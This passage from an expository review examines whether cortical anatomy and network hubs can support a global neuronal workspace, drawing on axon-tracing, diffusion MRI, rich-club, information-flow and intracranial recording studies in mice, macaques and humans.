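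The large layer V cells that best suit dendritic integration theory are therefore not the ones with the most extensive cortical axons, but they could still take part in longer loops through the thalamus. Macaques may differ from mice. Markov and colleagues filled nine feedforward neurons with dye in layer V of macaque visual area V2, and four had dendrites that reached layer I.

Dehaene and colleagues start from the axon, which determines where a neuron can send signals, while Aru, Suzuki and Larkum start from the dendrites, which determine what signals it can combine. Neurons in layers II/III also have tufts in layer I, as did all the upper-layer cells that Markov and colleagues filled, so anatomy alone does not restrict the combining of feedforward and feedback signals to layer V. A workspace could use layer III and layer VI cells to transmit signals and layer V cells to integrate them,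 in which case "workspace neuron" would refer to several types of cell with different functions.

### How far the axon of a single neuron reaches

A retrograde tracer identifies the cells that project to a given area but does not show where else their axons go. If an area sends signals to thirty others, each of its projecting neurons might reach all thirty or only one. To find out, researchers label a small number of neurons, image the brain in thin slices and follow each axon to all its endings.

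Yamashita, Vavladeli and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse Long-Range Axonal Projections of Excitatory Layer 2/3 Neurons*, studied the part of the mouse cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. They labelled many layer II/III neurons there at once and found ten concentrations of axon endings elsewhere, nine in the cortex and one in the striatum, a structure beneath it. They then traced 15 single neurons. Six projected strongly to the secondary whisker area and sent no axons to the motor cortex. The other nine projected to the motor cortex, and only a few of them had even weak branches in the secondary area. Most also reached some of the remaining targets, in varying combinations, and a few had only one target.

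Other mouse neurons reach much further. *A platform for brain-wide imaging and reconstruction of individual neurons* describes five cortical neurons that together innervated 28 brain regions. The longest axon measured 121 millimetres, including all its branches, and one layer V neuron spanned nearly the entire width of the brain. Wang and colleagues found 10 to 91 targets per cell, with the lowest count in a somatosensory area and the highest in the secondary motor cortex. These counts include weak targets, many with less than a millimetre of axon. The mouse has only about 42 cortical areas, so the count of 91 must include targets in both hemispheres, structures outside the cortex, or both. Even so, a few mouse neurons come close to contacting most of the cortex directly.

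Primate neurons appear to be more selective. A team led by Jun Yan at the Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology (CEBSIT) in Shanghai reconstructed 2,231 neurons from 19 parts of the macaque prefrontal cortex and published the results in *Cell*. CEBSIT's *Single-neuron projectomes of macaque prefrontal cortex reveal primate-specific connectivity principle* (2025) reports that the neurons fell into 32 types by the pattern of their projections. Compared with mouse prefrontal neurons, they had longer main axons but fewer side branches, and the branched endings at their targets were smaller relative to the brain. Different types projected to the parietal and temporal lobes.

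The macaque neurons generally reach either the temporal or the parietal lobe, which fits poorly with the idea of a workspace neuron that contacts many kinds of processor. In the simplest version of that idea, a prefrontal neuron that represents a face would send the same signal to the temporal areas that recognise faces and to the parietal areas that guide attention. The separation resembles the parallel prefrontal circuits between areas that Goldman-Rakic described, but the new data show specialisation in single cells.

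Markov and colleagues also found that few neurons send both feedforward and feedback signals. They injected one tracer into V1 of macaques and another into V4, then looked for cells containing both. V2 and V3 lie between these areas and send feedback to V1 and feedforward signals to V4. Fewer than 1% of the labelled cells in V2, and 2.2% in V3, projected to both. In areas above V4, where both projections count as feedback, the share rose from 6% to 30% with distance in the hierarchy. So some neurons send one signal to several areas, and this seems to be most common in feedback from the deep layers of higher areas.

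Even in the mouse, single neurons are specialised. Yan's group has also reconstructed nearly 20,000 neurons from across the mouse cortex. *Dr. YAN Jun's research group collaboratively revealed the organizing principles* (CEBSIT, 2025) describes 346 neuron types, classified by projection pattern, and seven modules, which are groups of densely interconnected cortical columns. In an earlier study of 6,357 mouse prefrontal neurons, *Single-neuron projectome of mouse prefrontal cortex*, Gao, Liu and colleagues found that each of four known networks of cortical areas received axons from its own group of neuron types.

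No neuron in these studies reaches every processor. An area reaches far more of the cortex than any one of its neurons does, because its neurons have different targets. Whether the area broadcasts depends on what those neurons signal. For example, an area might have one group of cells projecting to parietal cortex and another projecting to temporal cortex. If local connections make both groups represent the same object, both lobes receive that content, possibly in different forms. If the first group represents the object's position and the second its identity, the lobes receive different content. Tracing axons cannot distinguish these cases, because the connections are the same in both. Distinguishing them would require recordings from neurons with known targets while the animal is aware of a stimulus.

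### Dense connections between areas

Markov and colleagues divided the macaque cortex into 91 areas and measured the input to 29 of them. They found 536 of the 812 (29 × 28) possible one-way connections among those 29, a graph density of 66%. Earlier compilations had given lower densities, between 5% and 37%, partly because some compilers treated untested connections as absent. Two of the 29 areas together received direct input from the entire cortex.

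The density depends strongly on distance:

| Distance from the target area | Share of areas that project to it |
|---|---|
| Under 10 mm | 99% |
| 10–20 mm | 85% |
| 20–40 mm | 50–60% |
| 40 mm or more | Under 40% |

At a density of 66%, most pairs of areas without a direct connection should be linked through a single intermediate area. If every unconnected pair is two steps apart, the average path length among the 29 areas is 0.66 × 1 + 0.34 × 2 = 1.34. This cortex therefore comes close to the reach a workspace would need.

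However, a connection of a few axons counts the same towards graph density as one of many thousands. The macaque connections varied in strength by five orders of magnitude. When Markov and colleagues left out those with fewer than ten labelled cells per injection, the density fell to 53%. Only about 20% of all cortical connections run between areas, and about 5% of the total extend beyond immediate neighbours.

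The number of projections of length d falls off as

p(d) = c × e^(−λd), with λ = 0.188 per millimetre,

where c is a constant. At this rate the number halves about every 3.7 millimetres, so for every 280 projections that run 10 millimetres, only about one runs 40 millimetres. The number of cells in a long connection can be very small while the connection still counts as one in the graph.

Markov and colleagues compared direct and indirect routes with a simple model. They took the fraction f of an area's input that comes from a given source as the probability that activity in the source will trigger activity in the area. The probabilities multiply along a route with several steps. If a direct long connection has f = 0.001 and each of the two steps through a nearby area has f = 0.1, the indirect route has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, ten times that of the direct one. When they removed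 the weakest connections one by one, the network's overall efficiency on this measure stayed constant until its density had fallen to about 24%. The removed connections averaged 27 millimetres in length, compared with 16 for those that remained.

In this model, most of the long connections contribute almost nothing to the bulk transfer of information. Markov and colleagues suggest that they might help distant areas to synchronise their activity. The workspace theory holds that long connections transmit content, which would require either that a few are much stronger than the rest or that a small number of axons can have a large effect. The model may underestimate long connections, because it treats each step as an independent event and measures strength by the number of cells, which leaves out differences in synaptic strength.

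### Sparse connections between neurons

Rosen and Halgren (2022), in *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, estimated how many axons connect areas of the human cortex. Nobody can inject tracers into living people, so they started from diffusion MRI, which detects the direction in which water moves in tissue. Water moves more easily along axons than across them, so software can draw "streamlines" along the likely paths of axon bundles. Streamlines give the relative strength of connections but not the number of axons, so Rosen and Halgren needed a conversion factor.

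Rosen and Halgren used the corpus callosum to estimate how many axons each streamline represents. The corpus callosum had an average cross-section of 689 square millimetres in 1,065 people, and microscope studies of post-mortem tissue had found about 370,000 axons per square millimetre, which gives about 260 million axons. The scans had produced an average of 125 million streamlines between the hemispheres. Dividing the number of axons by the number of streamlines for each person gave an average of 2.00 axons per streamline. Rosen and Halgren then applied this ratio to the connections among 360 areas, 180 in each hemisphere.

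An estimated 2.43 billion axons run between cortical areas, and the cortex has about 11.5 billion pyramidal cells. At most 22% of these cells could therefore send an axon out of their own area. Since 51% of the axons go only to an adjacent area, fewer than 11% of the cells project any further. The median number of axons between two areas is about 6,200 if they are in the same hemisphere and about 1,300 if they are in different hemispheres.

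Dividing 11.5 billion pyramidal cells among 360 areas gives about 32 million cells per area, or 64 million per pair of areas. With 6,200 axons between the two areas in a pair, there is about one axon for every 10,000 cells. Connecting every neuron with every neuron in the other areas would require about 100 billion times as many axons as the cortex has.

This is compatible with the macaque result because one study counts connections between areas and the other counts connections between neurons. Suppose two areas have 1,000 neurons each and a single axon runs from one to the other. In a graph of areas, the first area is connected to the second. But if the axon contacts only one neuron, only one of the million possible connections from neurons in the first area to neurons in the second exists. Two-thirds of the pairs of areas can therefore be connected even though almost all pairs of neurons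 are not.

Pairs of areas also differ widely in how many axons connect them. If the 2.43 billion axons were spread evenly over the 64,620 pairs, each pair would have about 38,000, several times the median, so a minority of pairs must have most of the axons. Rosen and Halgren estimated that about 58,000 axons link the core parts of Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which are important for producing and understanding speech. That is well above the median, but fewer than two axons for each word in an average university student's vocabulary. Only about 1–5% of the axons in the middle of the large tracts between these regions run the whole way. Most join and leave at points in between.

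They estimated that fewer than 10 axons per square millimetre of cortex connect the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories. The cortex has about 92,300 neurons per square millimetre. They concluded that these two regions probably interact through other areas.

### How reliable the count is

The estimate rests on a few assumptions. The number of streamlines has to be proportional to the number of axons, with about the same ratio within a hemisphere as between hemispheres. Comparisons with tracers in macaques show only a moderate correlation between streamlines and labelled cells, and Rosen and Halgren consider their own figures correct to within about a factor of ten. Hilgetag and Zikopoulos add that axons in the corpus callosum run in an orderly parallel arrangement, while other tracts are more varied, so a ratio from one may not suit the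 other. (Hilgetag edited Rosen and Halgren's paper for the journal.)

The best check is the volume of the white matter. If each axon takes up as much room as in the corpus callosum, 2.43 billion axons would fill about 96% of it. Many more would fit only if they were thinner, and most measurements of axon density in different tracts agree to within a factor of two. Rosen and Halgren also simulated a case in which the scans miss half of the shortest axons and the axons there are packed twice as tightly, but the median rose by only 36%. With streamlines from a different method, the median fell below 6,200, to about 1,100 axons according to the main text or about 2,500 according to a supplementary caption.

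The conclusion would hold even if the estimate were ten times too low. In that case, 62,000 axons would connect two average areas, which is still only one for every 1,000 pyramidal cells.

### Brain size

The macaque's 66% may not apply to humans, because larger brains have sparser connections. Changeux, Goulas and Hilgetag (2020) explain why in *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*. The human brain has about 87 billion neurons and the macaque brain 6.4 billion, but the number of synapses per neuron stays roughly constant. If that number grew in proportion to the number of neurons, the white matter would take up an impossible amount of space. With about 10 billion neurons and 10,000 synapses on each, the chance that one randomly chosen neuron connects to another is about one in a million.

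They argue that this sparseness has advantages, such as keeping local patterns of activity separate and stable. It also creates a difficulty for the theory Changeux helped to found, because the human brain is less well connected overall than that of a smaller primate, yet Changeux and colleagues expect the workspace's long-range connections to have expanded in humans. They propose that the workspace consists of long-axon pyramidal neurons in a tightly connected core of areas, so that global exchange does not depend on the average connection. The theory therefore relies more on the pattern of the network than it did in 1998.

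### What a few thousand axons can do

Rosen and Halgren caution against equating the number of axons with their influence. A long axon may be thicker than others, branch more widely at its target or form stronger synapses. In their example, only about 5% of the synapses in the layer of the primary visual cortex (V1) that receives signals from the eyes come from the relevant part of the thalamus, but these have an outsized effect on the neurons there. Hilgetag and Zikopoulos add that synapses close to a cell body can be especially effective, and that local circuits can amplify a weak incoming signal.

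The typical connection between two cortical areas is less favourable than the visual example. Suppose all 6,200 of its axons run in one direction and each forms 10,000 synapses in the target area. That makes 62 million synapses for 32 million pyramidal cells, or about two per cell. This is 0.02% of a cell's 10,000 synapses, and the thalamic share in V1 is 250 times larger. A long connection could compensate by concentrating its endings on a small part of the target area, but Rosen and Halgren note that nobody has convincingly demonstrated this. Without such concentration, the signal needs considerable amplification once it arrives.

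Having so few axons limits how strongly one area can affect another more than it limits what content they can specify. Twenty axons that each either fire or stay silent can form about a million different patterns, and 6,200 can form vastly more. Real neurons are noisy and often carry overlapping information, but a few thousand of them could plausibly indicate which face or word has been selected. They could not copy the full activity of 32 million cells. If the cortex broadcasts anything over such connections, it probably sends a compressed version, from which local circuits in the receiving area reconstruct what that area needs.

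Cortical areas can therefore be roughly described as connected "all-to-all", in the sense that most can reach most others in one or two steps. This is not true of individual neurons, and it does not mean that every area can send every other a strong, detailed signal directly. For example, Yan and Yu compared MRI scans with tracers in macaques and found that a pathway from prefrontal cortex to the back of the brain, which researchers had thought was continuous, passes through several synapses. Content therefore depends on relay areas to reach the whole cortex.

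## Hubs and densely connected cores as the workspace

Some cortical areas lie on far more of the indirect routes between other areas than the rest do. Around 2010, researchers began to look for the workspace among these areas. Diffusion MRI had by then mapped connections across the whole human brain, so they could measure how well connected an area is instead of estimating it from the thickness of its upper layers. This approach defines the workspace by a region's position in the network rather than the type of cell it contains, so structures outside the cortex can also be part of it.

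### Degree, betweenness, rich clubs and cores

The simplest measure of a hub is its degree, the number of edges it has. If edges have a direction, a node has one degree for incoming edges and another for outgoing ones. Betweenness measures how often a node v lies on the shortest routes between other nodes:

b(v) = Σ σ(s, t, v) / σ(s, t).

The sum runs over every pair of nodes s and t other than v. σ(s, t) is the number of shortest routes between them, and σ(s, t, v) is the number of those that pass through v. If two nodes have three shortest routes between them and one passes through v, that pair adds 1/3 to v's betweenness.

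Hubs do not have to be well connected to each other. A network has a rich club when its high-degree nodes share more edges than their degrees alone would lead one to expect. Van den Heuvel and Sporns (2011), in *Rich-Club Organization of the Human Connectome*, measure this with the rich-club coefficient,

Φ(k) = 2E / (N(N − 1)),

where N is the number of nodes with more than k edges and E is the number of edges among them. This is the graph density of the high-degree nodes. Such nodes are likely to share edges by chance, so researchers shuffle the network's edges many times, keep each node's degree fixed, and divide Φ(k) by its average in the shuffled networks. Suppose ten hubs share 36 of their 45 possible edges, which gives a coefficient of 0.8. If the shuffled networks average 0.6, the normalised coefficient is 1.33. Values above 1 over a range of k indicate a rich club.

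Hubs also differ in whether they connect distant parts of the network. Researchers divide a network into modules, groups of nodes with many edges inside the group and few leading out of it, and calculate a node's participation coefficient,

P = 1 − Σ (k_m / k)²,

where k is the node's degree and k_m is the number of its edges that go to module m. A node with all 12 of its edges in one module has a coefficient of 0. If it has three edges in each of four modules, the coefficient is 1 − 4 × (1/4)² = 0.75. A connector hub, which has a high value, links modules to one another, while a provincial hub mainly serves its own.

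In *The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition* (2012), Shanahan requires the hubs of a connective core to be few, central to the whole network and richly connected to each other. He gives no formula for identifying a core and no threshold for any of these properties, so anyone looking for one in real data has to choose a measure and a cut-off.

### Shanahan's argument for a core

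Shanahan asks what kind of brain can combine experiences acquired separately. One example is a crow named Betty, who had to get a bucket out of a tube with only a straight piece of wire and succeeded by bending the wire into a hook. She had apparently combined her experience of bending pliable materials with her experience of using tools to get food, although nothing in the situation indicated that the two belonged together.

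He starts from the idea that a brain contains a large and growing repertoire of specialised processes for sensing, remembering and acting. An unfamiliar problem may require a coalition of processes that have never worked together. Not all useful coalitions can be wired in beforehand, so the brain must be able to form new ones from almost any combination of processes. It must also let one coalition take control, because one body cannot move left and right at the same time.

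Shanahan argues that one brain region can influence another directly only if axons connect them. On the internet, by contrast, data can travel between two computers by many routes, so the cables reveal little about which computers are communicating. Connecting each group of neurons directly to every group it might need would take a prohibitive amount of wiring. A core avoids this because signals from any part of the forebrain can funnel into it and fan out again.

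Shanahan gives the core three functions. The first is to broadcast. The sight of the wire activates visual areas, which influence the core, which in turn activates processes all over the forebrain for pushing, pecking or prodding with such an object. Each process responds or fails to respond on its own, so no central mechanism has to work out which ones are relevant. The second is to couple processes by carrying signals between any two of them. The third is to provide a place where coalitions compete. Unlike a telephone network, which shares its limited capacity among its customers, the core lets the winning coalition shut out its rivals until it breaks up and another takes over. A brain with billions of neurons working in parallel therefore goes through states one at a time, much as Baars described.

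The wiring argument is a convincing case against connecting everything to everything, but it does not establish that the alternative must have hubs. In one of Shanahan's earlier models, a network of oscillators grouped into modules, temporary coalitions formed and broke up without a connective core. The models he describes that had a workspace or core did not address how coalitions form, so none of them tested the whole hypothesis. He also warns that the bird experiments only motivate the hypothesis, and that using it to explain them in detail would probably produce a just-so story.

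### An example with twelve nodes

In a network of 12 nodes, joining every pair takes 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 edges and puts every node one step from every other. If three of the nodes are hubs, joined to one another (3 edges) and to each of the other nine nodes (27 edges), these 30 edges are enough to keep all nodes within two steps of each other. The reduction is greater in larger networks. For the 360 areas in Rosen and Halgren's study, joining every pair would take 64,620 edges, while three such hubs would need only 1,074.

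A network can also save edges without hubs. For example, the 12 nodes could be arranged like the hours on a clock face, with each node joined to the nodes one and three places away on both sides and to the node opposite. The node at 12 then has edges to 1, 3, 6, 9 and 11. Each of the other six nodes is next to one of these, so it is two steps from 12. The same is true starting from any other node. This network also has 30 edges and no two nodes more than two steps apart, but all its nodes are alike.

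| Network of twelve nodes | Edges | Longest path | Edges per node | Betweenness per node | After the loss of three nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair joined | 66 | 1 | 11 | 0 | The other nine still have direct edges to one another |
| Three hubs | 30 | 2 | 11 for hubs, 3 for the rest | 12 for hubs, 0 for the rest | If the hubs are lost, the other nine have no edges |
| Clock face | 30 | 2 | 5 | 3 | Signals can still get from any remaining node to any other |

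A network can therefore have wide reach without a core, even when edges are scarce. The hubs do add a bottleneck, since all signals between the nine outer nodes have to go through the three hubs, where contents could compete and one could shut out the rest. On the clock face, traffic spreads evenly over all the nodes, so competition would need some other mechanism.

The hubs of the three-hub network form a connective core in Shanahan's sense, but they are not a rich club by the formal test. Each hub has an edge to every other node, so no other arrangement of edges is possible with the same degrees. Shuffling the edges therefore changes nothing, and the normalised rich-club coefficient is exactly 1, whereas the test requires a value above 1.

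### The human rich club

Van den Heuvel and Sporns scanned 21 healthy people with diffusion MRI and divided each brain into 82 regions, 68 in the cortex and 14 beneath it. They counted two regions as connected if a streamline touched both. They built a group network from the connections that appeared in at least 75% of participants and compared it with 1,000 shuffled networks. Twelve regions formed a rich club: the precuneus (on the inner face of the parietal lobe), superior frontal cortex, superior parietal cortex, hippocampus, putamen and thalamus, each in both hemispheres.

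The review *Rich-club in the brain’s macrostructure* reports that every region has at least one connection to the rich club. It also reports that rich-club regions account for about 69% of all connection paths and 40% of the total communication cost, which researchers estimated from the number and length of streamlines. In simulations, weakening connections within the club reduced the network's efficiency more than weakening the club's connections to other regions or connections chosen at random.

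These properties suit a workspace, but the 12 regions fit the 1998 proposal poorly. Half of them lie outside the six-layered cortex, so their neurons cannot be pyramidal neurons of layers II/III. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which the proposal put first, is not listed by name, although the large superior frontal region covers some of the upper prefrontal cortex.

Region size is a problem because a large region is more likely to touch a streamline than a small one. Van den Heuvel and Sporns calculated a version that corrected for volume but focused on the uncorrected results, since the correction might go too far. Distance may also bias the results. The software follows a streamline in small steps, and at each step it may stop or go astray, so the number of streamlines between two regions tends to fall with distance. The method may therefore miss some of the long connections that matter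 most to the theory.

### The macaque bow tie

Tracers do not have this problem. In *Rich Club Organization of Macaque Cerebral Cortex*, Harriger, van den Heuvel and Sporns (2012) found a rich club in data compiled from many tracing studies. Markov and colleagues distrust such compilations because they combine different methods and maps of the cortex, so they searched for a core in their own data on 29 areas. They found 13 cliques, groups of areas with every possible connection among them, each containing ten areas. These pointed to a core of 17 areas, with the other 12 forming a periphery.

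| Connections | Share of possible connections that exist |
|---|---|
| Within the core | 92% |
| Between core and periphery | 54% |
| Within the periphery | 49% |

The core includes all seven prefrontal areas that Markov and colleagues injected, three of them dorsolateral. It also includes area 7A in the inferior parietal cortex, area 7m on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, one cingulate area and several areas in the upper temporal lobe. Of all the proposed cores, this one comes closest to the areas singled out in the 1998 argument.

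Markov and colleagues draw the network as a bow tie with the core as the knot. Areas in the left wing, such as the visual areas V1, V2 and V4 and the primary motor cortex, send mostly feedforward connections to the core and receive feedback from it. The smaller right wing has the reverse pattern. The left wing might supply the core with material to process, and the right wing might monitor or coordinate, but the anatomy only suggests these functions.

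Connections between the core and the periphery are weaker on average than connections within either of them. This fits poorly with a workspace located in the core, which would rely on these weaker connections to collect content from many processors and return it to them.

The same data undermine a common argument for the importance of hubs. Many researchers, including Shanahan, describe the brain as a small-world network, in which most connections are between neighbours but a modest number of long shortcuts keep paths about as short as in a randomly wired network. Markov and colleagues simulated a ring of 1,000 nodes and moved some of its edges at random. When the ring was sparse, moving a few edges shortened the paths greatly. Above a density of about 42%, moving edges made hardly any difference, because the ring already had enough edges to keep paths short. The macaque network's density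 of 66% is well above that level.

A rough calculation suggests that the short paths depend little on the core. If the 17 core areas disappeared, two peripheral areas would still have a 49% chance of a direct connection, and ten other peripheral areas could relay a signal between them. If the connections among these areas were random, only about 3% of pairs would need more than two steps. Real connections cluster by region, so the true figure is probably higher, and many of the remaining connections are weak. Even so, in a map that records only whether a connection exists, losing the core would disrupt short paths far less than losing the hubs would in the 12-node network.

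A defender of the small-world picture can reply that areas are the wrong unit. The cortex is sparsely connected at the level of single neurons, and Markov and colleagues accept that it may be a small world at finer scales, such as patches a few millimetres wide. Shanahan's wiring argument is about groups of neurons, so a dense graph of areas does not refute it. That graph also still has a distinct core, whose connection density of 92% is far above that of the rest.

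Markov and colleagues generated random networks in which connections became exponentially rarer with distance, at the rate they had measured in the macaque. These networks contained about as many cliques as the real cortex. Random networks in which distance had no effect contained no cliques of eight or more areas. A dense core may therefore be a by-product of the large amount of resources that long axons require. It could still serve as a workspace, but its existence is not evidence that the cortex evolved to broadcast.

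### A rich club defined by the flow of information

In *Revisiting the global workspace orchestrating the hierarchical organization of the human brain*, Deco, Vidaurre and Kringelbach (2021) looked for regions that exchange information during many different activities. An anatomical map cannot show this, because it is the same whatever a person is doing. The researchers used functional MRI data, which track brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, from 1,003 people at rest and about as many doing each of seven tasks. The tasks involved memory, movement, gambling, language, social judgement, emotion and reasoning about relations. For the main analysis they divided the brain into 80 regions, 18 of them below the cortex.

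For each pair of regions, X and Y, Deco and colleagues measured how much X's past activity helps predict Y's next activity, beyond what Y's own past predicts. They divided this by the total that the two pasts predict together. If both pasts together provide one bit of information about Y's next state, and Y's own past provides 0.8 of it, the flow from X to Y is 0.2. The measure is directional, since the flow from Y to X can differ. Because it measures only prediction, a third region that drives both X and Y could produce a flow between them.

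Deco and colleagues then searched for a "functional rich club", the largest set of regions with a significantly higher score than other sets of the same size. With some algebra, their score becomes

score = (flow within the set) + (flow into the set) − (flow out of the set).

They took the workspace to be the regions that belonged to the club in all seven tasks and at rest. These eight regions were the left precuneus, left posterior cingulate cortex, left and right isthmus cingulate (the rear end of the cingulate cortex), left nucleus accumbens, left putamen, right hippocampus and right amygdala. Some of the left-right asymmetry depends on the strict cut-off, since accepting regions that belonged in seven of the eight conditions adds the right posterior cingulate and right nucleus accumbens.

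Deco and colleagues tested whether the club matters using a computer model of the whole brain. The model's pattern of flows correlated at 0.6 with the pattern measured at rest. Removing the club from the model lowered the correlation by 0.28, compared with 0.16 for removing other regions. Removing only four members of the club did no more damage than removing four other regions, but removing five did more. This is good evidence that the club is important to the model, but the model reproduces the data only moderately well, so it is a limited guide to what a real injury would do.

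More fundamentally, the score penalizes a set for information that flows out of it, so a region that sends a lot to the rest of the brain is less likely to qualify. The method finds places where information converges, but a workspace also has to send its content back out. Requiring constant membership is also questionable, because Dehaene and Naccache had described a workspace that different circuits join and leave from moment to moment. A region that carries the content of only one task would not be in the intersection.

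### Gateways and broadcasters

Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2024), in *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition*, distinguish the regions that bring information into the workspace from those that distribute it. Their method separates two kinds of information that a pair of sources can carry. Redundant information is available from either source alone, like the part of a scene that either eye can see. Synergistic information is available only from both together, like the depth that comes from comparing the two eyes' views. In the extreme case, each source alone is uninformative. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and reports only whether they match, seeing one coin gives no clue to the report, which can be worked out only by seeing both.

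Luppi and colleagues used functional MRI scans of 100 people at rest to identify workspace regions, with the brain divided into 454 regions. For each pair of regions, they measured how much the past activity of both predicts about their joint future activity. Synergy is the part that remains after subtracting what the better predictor of the two predicts alone. They ranked the regions by total synergy and by total redundancy, and assigned a region to the workspace if it ranked higher for synergy than for redundancy. The workspace regions were mostly prefrontal and parietal.

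Luppi and colleagues divided the workspace into gateways and broadcasters by comparing regions' participation coefficients. Gateways are regions with synergistic interactions that extend to relatively many modules, which Luppi and colleagues interpret as combining different inputs. Broadcasters are regions with redundant interactions that extend to relatively many modules. They chose redundancy for broadcasters because a broadcast puts copies of the same information in many places. The gateways were mainly in the default mode network, which includes the precuneus, the posterior cingulate cortex, the medial prefrontal cortex and the inferior parietal cortex. The broadcasters were mainly in the executive control network, especially the lateral prefrontal cortex, where the global neuronal workspace theory also places them.

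That agreement is encouraging, but the measure doesn't fully support the labels. Synergy and redundancy in this study have no direction, as Luppi and colleagues acknowledge. If the lateral prefrontal cortex shares information with many modules, it may have sent that information, received it, or got it from the same source as they did. The ranking is also relative, so almost every workspace region falls into one group or the other, even if it does little broadcasting in absolute terms. And the participants were resting, which Luppi and colleagues note may exaggerate the role of the default mode network and understate that of the lateral prefrontal cortex.

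The same study compared conscious and unconscious people, with 15 volunteers before, during and after propofol anaesthesia and 22 patients with long-term disorders of consciousness after brain injury. Luppi and colleagues looked for connections that had less integrated information in both kinds of unconsciousness and recovered when the volunteers woke up. Integrated information is a measure that includes synergy and the information regions transfer to each other. All the regions they found were gateways. Some broadcasters showed increases, though these changed with the method of analysis. On this evidence, unconsciousness may have more to do with a failure to bring information together in the workspace than with a failure to send it out.

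### Where the lists of regions disagree

| Region | Van den Heuvel and Sporns | Markov and colleagues (macaque) | Deco and colleagues | Luppi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precuneus | Yes | Yes (area 7m) | Left only | Gateway |
| Posterior cingulate | No | Not among the 29 areas | Left only | Gateway |
| Lateral prefrontal | No | Yes | No | Broadcaster |
| Inferior parietal | No | Yes (area 7A) | No | Gateway |
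| Hippocampus | Yes | Cortical areas only | Right only | Not highlighted |
| Putamen | Yes | Cortical areas only | Left only | Not highlighted |
| Thalamus | Yes | Cortical areas only | No | Not highlighted |

Only the precuneus is on all four lists, if area 7m counts as its macaque counterpart, and the 1998 argument from layers did not single it out. The sharpest disagreement is over the lateral prefrontal cortex. It is central to the theory, part of the macaque core and, according to Luppi and colleagues, the main broadcaster, but it is missing from the workspace that Deco and colleagues identified. The penalty for outgoing flow may be part of the reason, since it would count against a region that broadcasts.

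Differences between species and between brain maps do not explain all of this. Deco and colleagues also calculated an anatomical rich club for the same 80 regions, and it shared only the left precuneus and the right isthmus cingulate with their functional workspace. Anatomical rich clubs also differ between studies. Deco and colleagues' version includes the insula, which van den Heuvel and Sporns do not list, and leaves out the hippocampus and putamen, which van den Heuvel and Sporns include.

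Deco and colleagues and Luppi and colleagues both regard the different measures as complementary. That is reasonable, because a region can have many connections without receiving much information during a given task, and can receive much information without passing it on. But it also means that "the workspace is the brain's set of hubs" is a specific claim only with a particular measure, because the choice of measure determines whether the thalamus or the lateral prefrontal cortex is included.

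### Whether hubs broadcast

Wajnerman Paz (2022), in *The global neuronal workspace as a broadcasting network*, raises an objection that would apply even if all the lists agreed. Short paths, weak boundaries between modules and a rich club all make communication efficient, but broadcasting is only one kind of communication. Mathematicians who study networks distinguish it from two others:

- In broadcasting, one node's message goes to all the others.
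- In accumulation, the messages of all the nodes go to a single one.
- In gossip, every node starts with its own message and all of them end up with every message.

A well-connected set of hubs could help with any of these. Wajnerman Paz adds that existing network models of the workspace leave out the direction of signals. Deco and colleagues do account for direction, but they favor regions that receive more than they send, which describes accumulation better than broadcasting.

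He proposes working out what a network built to broadcast efficiently would look like, then checking whether the brain matches. In the original mathematical problem, each node that has the message can call one neighbour per round. The number of informed nodes can at most double each round, so 12 nodes need at least four rounds (from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 12). The fully joined network and the clock face both take four rounds. The three-hub network takes five, because the outer nodes can call only the hubs, so the hubs have to inform nearly all the outer nodes one by one.

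Under these rules, the network with a core is the worst of the three at broadcasting. But Wajnerman Paz points out that neurons send signals to many targets at once. If a node can call all its neighbours in the same round, the three-hub network never needs more than two rounds, the same as the clock face. The structure of an efficient broadcasting network therefore depends on facts about neural signalling that researchers would have to establish first.

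To run the test, researchers would divide the brain into modules and map the connections between them, noting how many synapses a signal has to cross on each route. For each module, they would compute the fastest routes for a message to reach all the others, which form a tree of one-way connections rooted in that module. They would then present a stimulus that a person consciously perceives and record the brain's electrical activity with scalp electrodes, focusing on the period 200 to 300 milliseconds after the stimulus, when the theory predicts ignition. They would use phase transfer entropy to estimate the direction in which rhythmic signals travel between modules. The signals should run outwards along the branches of the predicted tree if the workspace broadcasts them, but converge on one module if it accumulates them.

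Wajnerman Paz proposed this test but did not run it, and it would be hard to carry out. Each electrode picks up a mixture of signals from many parts of the brain, so researchers would have to reconstruct where each signal came from. A negative result would also be difficult to interpret, because the brain might broadcast by a slower route than the best one. The workspace that Shanahan and Luppi et al. describe has to gather information before sending it out, so testing only for a tree growing out of one module could miss it.

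## What happens to conscious access when long-range connections are lost

Recordings of brain activity can show that distant areas exchange signals when someone becomes conscious of a stimulus, but not whether the person would have missed it without that exchange. To find that out, researchers study people who have lost some of the connections, or they weaken the connections in a computer model.

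### Activity in long connections during conscious access

Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, recorded from electrodes in the brains of ten people with epilepsy, at 176 sites that doctors had chosen for clinical reasons. A word appeared for 29 milliseconds, and on some trials a pattern followed that kept the patient from seeing it. Patients judged the emotional tone of each word, doing well when it was visible and performing at chance when it was masked. To isolate the response to the word, the researchers subtracted the response to a blank screen shown with the same patterns.

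| | Masked word | Visible word |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that responded | 24% | 69% |
| Frontal sites that responded | 6 of 19 | 18 of 19 |
| Average duration of the response | 60 ms | 378 ms |

Masked and visible words first produced similar responses, which diverged after about 215 milliseconds in the occipital lobe, 275 in the temporal lobe and 347 in the frontal lobe. Between 300 and 500 milliseconds, visible words also increased phase synchrony, meaning that the relative timing of rhythms at two sites became more consistent from trial to trial. The increase was in rhythms of 13 to 30 cycles per second, although earlier workspace simulations had suggested faster ones. Synchrony between electrodes in opposite hemispheres rose with visible words and fell with masked ones. In the same period, activity at one site became a better predictor of later activity at another, in both directions, but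 only for visible words.

These results are good evidence that distant areas interact more when a person sees a word, but weaker evidence about the prefrontal cortex. All 19 frontal sites were in two patients, and none was in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which the 1998 proposal put first. Frontal and visual sites were rarely in the same patient, so Gaillard and colleagues could not properly test synchrony between them. A pattern also interrupted the masked words but not the visible ones, and, as in other masking studies, some of the late activity may come from the task.

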